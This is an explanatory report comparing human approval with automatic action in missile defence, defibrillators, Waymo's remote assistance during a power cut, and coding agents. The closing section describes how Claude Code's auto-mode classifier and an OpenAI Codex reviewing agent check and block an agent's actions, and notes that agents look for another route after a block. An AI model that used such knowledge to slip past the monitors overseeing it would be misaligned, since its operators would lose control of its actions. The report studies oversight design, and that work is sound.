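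The directive makes an exception for some defensive systems. Before 2023, the Department of Defense wording let "human-supervised" autonomous weapons select and engage targets to intercept "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". They could defend bases and vehicles with people in them, but could not select humans as targets. The 2023 version keeps this exception for "operator-supervised" systems that target equipment and extends it to the defence of deployed drones and robotic vehicles, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

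The rule permits a human on the loop, who supervises and can intervene, where a human in the loop, who must approve each engagement, would be too slow. It doesn't guarantee that the supervisor has time to intervene. The ban on targeting humans also doesn't help when the system mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile, as Patriot did twice.

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out that the directive itself lists many ways such weapons can fail, including human error, degraded communications and unanticipated situations. All three contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

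In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego responded with a letter to the defence secretary. He was worried about changes that might shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). He also asked how the new version would prevent autonomous systems from firing on US troops (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026).

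### The UN talks

No international treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons. Talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, from ABC News, notes that the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin in 2026.

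Around 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that the compromise lets countries propose rules that could be binding or optional. The compromise therefore leaves open whether a state would ever have to put a person in the loop.

### Whether a person should approve each engagement

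The case for a human decision on every shot is partly legal. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the British air chief marshal Brian Burridge, who held that the law of armed conflict creates an expectation that a person at the end of the chain makes the last assessment. That person has to judge whether the likely harm to civilians is proportionate, and checking a track against a list of criteria doesn't settle that. Having a named decision-maker also makes it easier to hold someone responsible.

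Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, want mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds, with people who can understand and challenge the machine's output. They warn that passive monitoring isn't enough. But they would allow more autonomy, with safeguards, when time is short, so they would not require human approval for every interception.

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argues in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute that a last-second override is the least trustworthy safeguard in combat, because the operator is under stress and often has no more information than the system. He proposes that people decide in advance how to balance missed threats against mistaken shots, then watch the system for signs that it is failing. If the cues that guide a good operator are systematic, he says, engineers can in principle build them into a model.

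In War on the Rocks, Michael Horowitz likewise argues that the important human judgement is the decision to authorise force, made before a weapon is deployed. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would replace talk of "the loop" with meaningful human control at several stages of a system's development and use.

The Tornado case supports Santoro's complaint about nominal approval. The crew relied on the computer's classification and an unanswered IFF signal, which the computer had already taken into account, so their approval was hardly an independent check. With a working link to headquarters, they might have learned that friendly jets were returning, and a human check could then have saved the aircraft. But human judgement had also failed at the design stage, because people chose the overly broad criteria long before the war, when they had no one-minute limit.

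The Vincennes case is stronger evidence against trusting a person to make the final decision, because the captain had more time and the correct data were on board. An automatic mode would have spared the airliner only if somebody had written a rule to hold fire on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code. It might have been safer to leave the decision to the captain but have the computer warn him that the aircraft was climbing.

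The Gettysburg case raises problems for both positions. A person made the decision and, according to the investigators, had enough information to get it right. Yet Santoro's alternative relies on people noticing when a system is going wrong, and the carrier group had weeks to deal with its failing IFF. An automatic mode using the same IFF would have lacked the same evidence that the jets were friendly.

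Inquiries like these can't show which arrangement is safer overall, because they begin only after a mistaken shot. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but didn't fire on it. Nobody publishes a count of such cases, or of how often a person prevented the shot, so there is no false alarm rate to compare.

One compromise is to require approval while the crew has time for it and switch to automatic mode when it doesn't. In the earlier example, with 100 seconds available and 20 needed per track, the switch would come at the sixth simultaneous track. This approach fits the Defense Science Board's view that automation suits heavy attacks, and it would have left a person in charge of the lone track in Kuwait. But it also gives the attacker some control over the mode, since launching a few cheap drones could force the system into automatic firing while many of the defender's aircraft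 are returning to land.

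## Defibrillators, where a fast shock can be a wrong one

Doctors have run trials comparing people and computers at deciding when to give the heart an electric shock, which nobody can do for decisions to fire a missile. In some of these comparisons, people were faster but less accurate than the computer, the opposite of the result in the first minefield simulation.

Most defibrillators in use rely on fixed rules written by engineers, not machine learning. They matter here because researchers have compared them with people, and with defibrillators programmed differently, on thousands of real patients.

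### When a shock helps

In cardiac arrest, the heart stops pumping blood. Sometimes its lower chambers quiver chaotically (ventricular fibrillation) or beat too fast to produce a pulse (ventricular tachycardia), and a shock can restore a normal rhythm. In other patients, the heart has no electrical activity, or has activity that produces no pulse, and a shock can't help. A person or a machine has to decide whether the rhythm is shockable. A missed hazard is a shockable rhythm that gets no shock, and a false alarm is a needless shock.

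The American Heart Association's *Part 9* (2025) reports that about 10% of people whom ambulance crews treat for cardiac arrest survive. Without cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chance of survival is commonly estimated to fall by 7–10% for each minute before a needed shock. The defibrillator maker ZOLL cites a study in casinos, where 74% of patients survived if the first shock came within three minutes and 49% if it came later.

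Seconds matter too, because rescuers stop chest compressions to read the rhythm and give the shock. Compressions by hand produce at best 30% of normal blood flow, according to *Cardiac Arrest*, a 2025 review. When compressions stop, the pressure in the main artery collapses within a few seconds, and restoring it takes several compressions.

*Perishock pause* (Cheskes, Schmicker and colleagues, 2011) studied 815 patients with shockable rhythms. Survival was 18% lower for every extra five seconds between the last compression and the shock, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Literature review*. Crews that pause for longer may also perform worse in other ways, so the pause may not explain the whole difference.

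A needless shock probably harms a patient in cardiac arrest mainly by interrupting chest compressions. In a conscious person with an implanted defibrillator, it is painful and frightening, and may damage the heart.

### People against automatic external defibrillators

With a manual defibrillator, a trained rescuer looks at the heart trace and decides whether to shock. With an automated external defibrillator (AED), the rescuer attaches the pads and stops compressions while the device analyses the rhythm. Most AEDs are semi-automatic. If the device advises a shock, the rescuer presses a button to deliver it without judging the rhythm themselves.

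*Pauses in chest compression and inappropriate shocks* (Kramer-Johansen, Edelson and colleagues, 2007) compared manual defibrillation, in which a person reads the heart rhythm, with automated external defibrillators (AEDs), using data from three ambulance systems and one hospital. *Part 6*, an international review of the evidence (Jacobs, Sunde and colleagues, 2010), reports that 26% of manual shocks were inappropriate, compared with 6% of AED shocks. But manual users left the patient without compressions for less of the time. *A comparison of biphasic manual and semi-automatic external defibrillation* (Moat and Neoptolemos, 2023) reports that they also delivered the shock a median of seven seconds sooner.

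A rough calculation suggests that people saved about as much time by shocking sooner than AEDs as they lost to extra needless shocks. For every 100 shocks that patients needed, people gave about 35 needless ones and AEDs gave about 6. If people gave each needed shock seven seconds sooner, they saved 700 seconds of pauses but gave 29 extra needless shocks, which works out to about 24 seconds saved per extra shock. The typical shock in the 2011 study interrupted compressions for about that long, since NEJM Clinician reports medians of 15.6 seconds before the shock and 8.3 seconds after.

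If a needless shock did no harm beyond the pause it causes in chest compressions, human control and the AED would perform about equally well. Rescuers have to pause to check the rhythm anyway, which favors human control, while any direct damage from the shock favors the AED. The gains and losses also fall on different patients, since only those with a shockable rhythm benefit from a quicker shock.

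*Comparison of hands-off time during CPR with manual and semi-automatic defibrillation* (Pytte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2007) also found more inappropriate shocks with manual defibrillation, in a laboratory test where paramedics resuscitated a manikin. Both methods detected every case of ventricular fibrillation, but 12% of the manual shocks were inappropriate, compared with none of the semi-automatic ones.

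### The first shock and the pause before it

However, crews with AEDs can be faster when time is measured from their arrival. Jacobs and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which crews with AEDs gave the first shock after 1.1 minutes, compared with 2.0 minutes for crews with manual defibrillators. Survival didn't differ significantly.

The largest comparison is *Manual Versus Semiautomatic Rhythm Analysis and Defibrillation for Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Nehme, Andrew and colleagues, 2017), which covers 14,776 arrests in Australia over ten years. The ambulance service switched to semi-automatic defibrillation in October 2012, after years of using the manual method.

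| Comparison | Measure of speed | Faster side | Inappropriate shocks, person and device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kramer-Johansen and colleagues | Time to reach the shock | Person, by 7 seconds | 26% and 6% |
| Pytte and colleagues | Share of time without compressions | Person, 20% against 30% | 12% and 0% |
| Randomised trial | Time to first shock | Device, 1.1 minutes against 2.0 | not given |
| Nehme and colleagues | Patients shocked within 2 minutes of arrival | Device, 69% against 59% | not given |

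A likely reason for the split is that crews with an AED can start following its prompts at once, but then have to keep their hands off the patient during every analysis. A person can read the trace in a few seconds and continue compressions while the defibrillator charges.

In Australia, Nehme and colleagues found that the odds of surviving to leave hospital were 29% lower under the semi-automatic protocol than under the manual one, even though first shocks came earlier. This result adjusts for differences between patients and for trends over time. For a patient with a 30% chance of survival under the manual protocol, it means a chance of about 23% under the semi-automatic one, with statistical uncertainty from 19% to 28%.

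Longer pauses could account for most of this. If the 18% figure applies to the odds of survival, seven extra seconds would lower them by 24%. But that assumes Australian crews' pauses grew by the difference found in the 2007 study, and something else may have changed along with the protocol.

Moat and Neoptolemos looked at much the same evidence and judged the semi-automatic method better at reducing both the time to the first shock and inappropriate shocks. Nehme and colleagues recommended that advanced crews train to use the manual method. The evidence supports both conclusions. The AED does better than a person on both time to first shock and needless shocks, but more patients may have died with it because they lost compressions, which neither measure includes.

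In two hospital studies, patients whose first rhythm was not shockable survived less often with AEDs, although they ought to gain most from a device that seldom gives a needless shock. In the study that Jacobs and colleagues cite, 15% of them survived with AEDs and 23% with manual defibrillators. In a cohort of 11,695 hospital arrests, Paul Chan and colleagues (2010) found that 10.4% of such patients survived when staff used an AED and 15.4% when they didn't. These patients didn't need a shock, but they still went without compressions while the device analysed their rhythm. Stewart, in *Automated external defibrillators in the hospital*, calls the hospitals' adoption of AEDs a "medical reversal", meaning that better evidence later counted against the practice.

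Even the first shock may not always be worth hurrying. Laerdal's *Research Supporting Q-CPR Measurement and Feedback Technology*, a device maker's collection of abstracts, reports that survival in Seattle fell after crews began giving AEDs top priority. When crews later began giving 90 seconds of CPR before the shock, survival rose from 24% to 30%, mainly among patients they had taken more than four minutes to reach. But two randomised trials in the review by Jacobs and colleagues found no benefit from doing CPR first, so the Seattle improvement may have had another cause.

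### How accurate people and devices can be

Human error rates can be well below 26%. *The association between manual mode defibrillation, pre-shock pause duration and appropriate shock delivery* (Cheskes, Hillier and colleagues, 2015) examined 339 manual shocks by two grades of paramedic. Only 1.0% of the shocks by the higher grade and 0.7% of those by the lower grade were inappropriate, about three shocks in all. The median pre-shock pause was 11 or 12 seconds. The study had no AED group, but its crews gave a smaller share of inappropriate shocks than the AEDs in the 2007 study.

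Their pauses could probably have been shorter. *Difficulty of cardiac arrest rhythm identification does not correlate with length* found that long pauses before defibrillation did not come from hard-to-read rhythms. Of 29 resident physicians who had recently served on resuscitation teams, 18 blamed long pauses on losing track of time and 16 blamed them on crowded rooms.

A device's apparent accuracy also depends on which error rate is measured. *Automated external defibrillator*, a 2025 analysis of cardiac arrests in children outside hospital, compared the device's advice with expert labels on 1,600 stretches of heart trace. The device wrongly advised a shock in 3 of 1,515 non-shockable cases, a false alarm rate of 0.2%. But shockable cases were so rare that those three made up almost 4% of all the times it advised a shock. So even when 6% of AED shocks are inappropriate, the false alarm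 rate can be very low, as in screening baggage for bombs.

The device missed 9 of the 85 shockable rhythms, or 11%. It caught 71 of 73 cases of ordinary ventricular fibrillation, but only 5 of 12 cases of very fine fibrillation or rapid tachycardia. Fine fibrillation looks a lot like a flat line, so people have trouble with it too. The older European advice was to withhold the shock when rescuers could not tell the two apart. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Adult Advanced Life Support* (Soar, Böttiger and colleagues, 2025) now recommends an immediate shock for fibrillation of any size.

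Guidelines have also changed on who should read the rhythm. In 2010, Jacobs and colleagues preferred the semi-automatic mode because they considered it easier to use and less likely to give needless shocks, but they allowed trained staff to use the manual mode. Soar and colleagues reserve manual defibrillators for rescuers who can identify the rhythm accurately within five seconds and, if a shock is needed, interrupt compressions for less than about five more seconds. If an AED is already in use when an advanced crew arrives, the crew should follow its prompts and switch to a manual defibrillator during a two-minute round of CPR when possible. Rescuers must therefore be fast to qualify for making the decision themselves, whereas in most of the earlier cases people had to justify being slower by being more careful.

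Fully automatic defibrillators, which deliver the shock without a button press, aren't necessarily faster either. In *Minimal instructions improve the performance of laypersons*, students used both semi-automatic and fully automatic devices. The semi-automatic ones were quicker in the second test, at 55.0 seconds against 59.6. The average time across both types fell by 24 seconds between the first test and the second, so a little instruction made far more difference than whether the user or the device triggered the shock.

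### Reading the rhythm during compressions

A defibrillator that could read the heart's rhythm during chest compressions would no longer have to trade accuracy for a shorter pause. This is difficult because each compression disturbs the heart trace.

*Cascade Skip-Connection BiLSTM Autoencoder for CPR Artifact Removal* (2026) measures how much noise from chest compressions affects one commercial AED algorithm. On clean recordings, the algorithm detected 98.6% of shockable rhythms (its sensitivity) and correctly classified 99.5% of the others as non-shockable (its specificity). With compression noise, its sensitivity for ventricular fibrillation fell from 100% to 72%. The researchers then trained a neural network to remove the noise before the unchanged algorithm analyzed the recordings, and sensitivity recovered to about 94%. Specificity for normal rhythms reached 98.8%, just short of the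 American Heart Association's 99% threshold.

Other groups classify recordings without first filtering out the compression noise. For *Comparison of Neural Network Structures for Identifying Shockable Rhythm During Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of network to do this with five-second recordings.

A device that detects 94% of fibrillation might be good enough if it gets another chance two minutes after a miss. Patients with fibrillation would then wait an average of about seven seconds longer for a shock, but would receive compressions the whole time. That could be better than pausing compressions for ten or more seconds at every analysis, although the delay would be uneven, with a few patients waiting two minutes longer and most not waiting at all.

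A more cautious design could analyse the heart rhythm during compressions and prompt for a pause only when the rhythm appeared shockable. In the recordings from children, about 95% of the heart traces were not shockable, so this would eliminate nearly all the pauses. The device would still miss some fibrillation, but a clean reading during the pause would prevent most false alarms from leading to shocks.

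This result comes from recordings. The American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines note that no study has tested noise filtering in real time on patients, and that rescuers use the filters only to help them read the trace by eye.

### Implanted defibrillators that wait

An implanted defibrillator counts as AI-only control in this report, even though it normally uses fixed rules. It sits in the chest of someone at risk, monitors every heartbeat and treats dangerous rhythms. Doctors choose the settings in advance, but nobody reviews the device's decisions before it acts. It can give a shock within 15 to 20 seconds of the start of fibrillation. For some fast rhythms it first tries pacing, a short burst of small electrical pulses that may stop the rhythm without a shock.

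The basic settings are how fast the heart must beat, and for how long, before the device reacts. With a low limit and a short wait, the device reacts early to dangerous rhythms, but it also reacts to harmless ones, such as a fast heartbeat that starts in the upper chambers.

MADIT-RIT, a randomised trial that Arthur Moss and colleagues published in 2012, tested three ways of setting implanted defibrillators. Its 1,500 patients had received the devices as a precaution and had not yet had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The table gives the wait before treatment at each heart rate (in beats per minute).

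| Programming | 170–199 | 200–249 | 250 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | no treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Over an average of 1.4 years, the two more patient programmings did better:

| Programming | Patients | Had inappropriate treatment | Had appropriate treatment | Died |
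|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | 20% | 22% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | 4% | 9% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | 5% | 6% | 21 (4.3%) |

Both changes cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by more than three-quarters. Most of these treatments were pacing, not shocks. The lower death rate was statistically significant in the high-rate group but narrowly missed the usual cut-off in the delayed group.

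The drop in appropriate treatment is more surprising. Treatment counts as appropriate if the device correctly identified a rhythm from the lower chambers. If all those patients had needed treatment, treating fewer than half as many should have caused harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) reports no increase in bad outcomes, which suggests that many of the slower rhythms stop by themselves. The conventional device had classified these rhythms correctly but treated them needlessly, an error that counts of missed hazards and false alarms would not include.

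Waiting makes sense when

share of episodes that resolve during the wait × harm of a needless treatment > share that still need treatment × harm of the delay

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 of 100 episodes at a moderate rate would stop on their own within a minute. Waiting is then worthwhile if the delay does each of the other 40 patients less than one and a half times the harm of a needless treatment. If only 5 of 100 very fast episodes would stop, waiting is worthwhile only if the delay does each of the other 95 patients less than about a twentieth of that harm. The delayed programming follows this logic. At 180 beats a minute, the heart usually still pumps enough blood for the patient to tolerate a minute's wait, but at 250 it may not, so the device waits only 2.5 seconds.

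The reason fewer patients died is less clear. The researchers suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks meant less damage to the heart, according to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, a report from the conference where Moss presented the trial. The American College of Cardiology says that pacing itself may have been harmful and that the finding on deaths needs further study. Two years later, Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* that the cause had still not been fully evaluated. Only 71 patients died in the whole trial, so the true effect on deaths could be much smaller than a halving, and it is much less certain than the reduction in needless treatment.

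All three groups had devices that could react within seconds, so the benefit came from not using the available speed, and it didn't require a person to check anything. Patriot might have gained from the same change, since the Tornado inquiry thought the computer would probably have corrected its own classification if the crew had waited.

Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic argued in an editorial on the MADIT-RIT trial that doctors should stop favouring quick detection and wait for certainty. In 2015 he led an international expert consensus that recommended waiting at least 6 to 12 seconds, or 30 heartbeats, before treatment. For patients like those in the trial, it recommended treating only heart rates above a limit of 185 to 200 beats a minute.

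Implanted defibrillators still give inappropriate shocks. In PRAETORIAN, a trial published in 2020, 7.3% of patients with conventional devices had at least one within four years, compared with 9.7% of patients whose device lay entirely under the skin, with no wire in the heart.

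## Driverless taxis that wait for a person to confirm

A driverless taxi sometimes sends a request to a person and waits for the answer, and the wait is longer when many other taxis are sending requests. Answers usually take seconds, but during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests that some stood at dark traffic lights for minutes. Singh and Szajnfarber's minefield model leaves out this problem because it assumes that a person is always available.

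### What the car decides and what it asks

Waymo's software does all the steering, braking and collision avoidance, according to the company's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. In an ambiguous situation, the software sends a question to a remote assistant, who might check whether the car is empty or suggest a path around an obstacle. The assistant can't steer, and the software may reject the advice. It resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone answers.

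By Baum and Laux's definition, the assistant isn't in the loop for those questions, because the car would have made the same decision without the assistant. A person can be in the loop when traffic lights are dark. The software treats dark lights as four-way stops, but it sometimes asks a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and the car waits for the answer before crossing.

According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines. A signal takes a median of 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and a centre in the US, and 250 milliseconds between a car and a centre abroad.

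Such transmission delays, which Senator Edward J. Markey criticised in his survey of seven companies, are tiny compared with the time a question can spend in a queue. It would be more useful to know how often the cars ask for help. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, states that all seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, and that no federal standards govern remote assistance.

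The person can also give the wrong answer. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", so the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport safety board, says that five other vehicles also passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

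### The San Francisco power cut

A fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). The timeline below combines Waymo's (2026) filing to the state regulator with the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark |
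| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
| About 5:00 pm | Confirmation requests rise far above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew, and ten minutes later is on hold |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
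| 6:00–8:00 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak |

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

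The stops total at least 53 hours. Some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Even if all of them had been at dark traffic lights, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop, so the software or a prompt human answer was usually good enough.

Waymo hasn't published the number of confirmation requests. At a regulator's conference in January, it also withheld the number of stops and said its cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the stop count three weeks later.

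Waymo blames the delays on the surge in requests, but the surge can't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two and a half hours earlier. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks, which may have slowed contact between cars and staff.

A second queue formed on Waymo's hotline for emergency services. City dispatchers made 31 calls totaling 2 hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls during another emergency and got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

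### Why the waiting time grew

A short calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose 600 cars share 15 assistants, or 40 cars each, and an average answer takes half a minute. The average number of assistants needed is

requests per minute × minutes per answer

On an ordinary day, each car sends a request every 30 minutes. The fleet then sends 20 requests a minute, which keeps 10 assistants busy. The waits below come from a standard queueing formula (Erlang C), which assumes that requests arrive independently and that the time needed to answer them varies.

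| Requests per minute | Assistants needed | Average wait before an assistant is free |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.6 seconds |
| 27 | 13.5 | 12 seconds |
| 29 | 14.5 | 51 seconds |
| 30 or more | 15 or more | grows without limit |

Now the power fails, and each car sends a request for help every 10 minutes. That makes 60 requests a minute, but the assistants can answer only 30, so the queue grows by 30 a minute. If this continued for an hour, 1,800 requests would be waiting, and the newest would be answered an hour later.

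In a real fleet, the queue can't grow forever, because a waiting car can't drive to the next dark light and send another request. In this example, the queue stops growing when 300 cars are waiting. The other 300 send 30 requests a minute, which is as many as the assistants can answer. Each car then waits ten minutes for an answer, and half the fleet is standing still at any moment. The queue reaches about 260 cars within the first 20 minutes, so a company that took 55 minutes to suspend its service would do so at least 35 minutes after the queue had nearly reached its limit.

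One assistant can comfortably handle forty cars on an ordinary day because the cars have unrelated problems. One may need help with a delivery van while another needs help with a fallen branch, and most need no help. If requests average 20 a minute, they will exceed 30 by chance only about once every 75 minutes, and the assistants soon catch up. A minute with 60 requests would almost never happen by chance, but a power cut can cause several in a row because every car in the area has the same problem at the same time.

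Waymo told Markey that it plans staffing using projected mileage and request rates by city and time of day. Records like these may cover few or no large power cuts. Waymo says its confirmation rules dated from its early deployment and had worked in smaller outages.

### What changed afterwards

In the example, the company would need more than 30 assistants to keep up with requests during the power cut, and two-thirds of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. Reducing the number of requests would be cheaper. If the cars sent a third as many, the original 15 assistants would be enough.

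Waymo's main change lets it mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and ask for fewer confirmations. It also added an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dark traffic lights, which should let it act sooner. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't say how many people it had added.

Companies can also take cars off the road before the queue forms. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will offer fewer robotaxis if necessary. When a storm flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026, Waymo reduced its fleet in advance and then paused the service. One of its cars still blocked a flooded intersection, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

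Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety specialist, told Fortune that the December stoppage was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants regulators to set rules for remote assistance, according to a Reuters analysis reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). California has one such rule, a 2024 law that gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a hotline on which first responders can reach a human operator within 30 seconds. The law doesn't limit how long a car may wait for a person to answer.

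The fleet is also growing. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's November recalls covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Maintaining 43 cars per assistant would require about 105 assistants on duty, and a larger fleet in one city would send more requests at once if the power failed again.

### When one incident leads to another

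A power cut affects many cars at once, but incidents can also cluster because one causes another, as when some robotaxis in San Francisco blocked others. According to a commentary by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is hard if they treat each car as a separate case.

Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model how a supervisor should respond when an AI's incidents cluster. Their AI works on a single project, such as a piece of software, rather than a fleet of cars. At any moment, either a person directs the work with the AI's help or the AI works alone with a small automatic safeguard. Incidents occur at this rate:

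rate = baseline + (1 − checking effort) × effect of past incidents

Each incident makes further ones more likely, but this effect fades over time. Checking effort runs from 0 to 1. At 1, incidents no longer lead to more incidents, but baseline incidents continue.

The supervisor wants a good, stable result but has to pay for human time, for checking and for each handover. A takeover isn't instant, since the supervisor chooses only how likely it is to happen soon. Yan and colleagues trained a program to make these choices by trial and error, then tested it on 4,096 simulated projects for each setting. These are the results when the AI starts in control:

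| Fixed cost of human time | Share of time under human control | Incidents per project | Projects with a burst of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% below normal | 76.0% | 5.05 | 36.7% |
| Normal | 46.4% | 5.40 | 45.9% |
| 25% above normal | 13.7% | 6.20 | 57.4% |

A burst means at least three incidents within one unit of time, and a project lasts eight units.

Most incidents in the model are unavoidable. The baseline rates add up to 0.6 per unit of time, or 4.8 per project, however much people check. When the total rises from 5.05 to 6.20, the incidents above that minimum rise from about 0.25 to 1.4, more than fivefold. When human time is expensive, people check harder while they are in control, but they are in control so rarely that total checking falls by about three-quarters.

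When incidents trigger each other more strongly, the program gives people more control. As the strength of this effect rises from 0.5 to 1.5 times its normal value, the share of time that people are in control rises from 0.9% to 73.6%. The number of incidents falls slightly, from 5.59 to 5.13, because the extra supervision more than offsets the greater danger.

There is some evidence that real incidents cluster. In two sets of records from AI agents, Yan and colleagues predicted errors better when they accounted for earlier errors. They call this analysis exploratory, and one set had only 52 incidents in its test data. The costs and the benefit of checking are assumptions.

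The model also has one supervisor, who oversees one project and learns of every incident immediately. Yan and colleagues note that slower detection could let incidents build up before anyone takes over. When a pool of staff is shared between cars, time spent on one car also keeps another waiting. These delays are worst during a cluster of incidents, which is when the model would otherwise allocate more human time.

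### What a stopped car costs

Waiting at a dark traffic light is usually the cautious choice for a driverless car's passengers, although some of the Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections and other drivers had to swerve around them. Most stops delay other people by only a few minutes, but occasionally one blocks an ambulance or a fire engine.

The city's fire records list three cases that day in which Waymos interfered with fire crews, or about one for every 530 long stops. If each case did as much harm as a crash, asking for confirmation would have to prevent at least one crash per 530 long stops to be worthwhile. This estimate is rough because not every stop involved a confirmation and the city says its records are incomplete. Waymo hasn't published how often its cars would make mistakes without confirmation at the crossings they ask about, so outsiders can't tell whether the waiting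 was worthwhile.

The city doesn't say what was wrong with the patient whose ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, but someone in cardiac arrest would have had almost no chance of surviving the wait. Stalled Waymos also blocked seven public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. In an earthquake, hundreds of stalled cars could block evacuation routes and emergency crews.

Some of this harm comes from where the car waits. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. A car that gets no answer within 30 seconds might do the same where there is room, and a ten-minute queue would then matter little.

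Asking fewer questions also carries a risk. During a power cut, police often direct traffic by hand, as they did in San Francisco. One of the November 2026 recalls was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, notes that Waymo's cars struggle at intersections where officers or city workers direct traffic. There is no evidence that the changes after the power cut caused this problem, but when a car asks for confirmation less often at dark intersections, a remote assistant is less likely to notice an officer in the road.

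## Software agents that ask permission or act alone

Waymo's cars sometimes wait for a person to confirm that it is safe to go, and coding agents can also wait for a person's approval before acting. A coding agent is an AI model that works on a software project by editing files and running commands. Most of its commands are harmless, but a wrong one can delete a database or publish a password. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both let users choose how many actions need approval.

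### Three permission modes

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code in manual mode asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In bypass mode, it skips these requests. In auto mode, a second AI model called the classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

| Mode | Who approves a risky action | If the user is away |
|---|---|---|
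| Manual | the user | the agent waits |
| Auto | the classifier | the agent continues, or looks for a safer way |
| Bypass | nobody | the agent continues |

The user is in the loop in manual mode. In the other two modes, the user can interrupt the agent, but usually too late to stop an individual command, so most actions are under AI-only control.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how a classifier reviews the agent's actions. The agent can read files and edit the project without review. Most other actions go through a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If this check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length before deciding. The agent receives the reason for any block and usually tries something else. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to stop and wait for a person's input.

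Codex normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, describes a mode in which a separate agent decides whether to approve those actions. Of 10,000 actions in one internal snapshot, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

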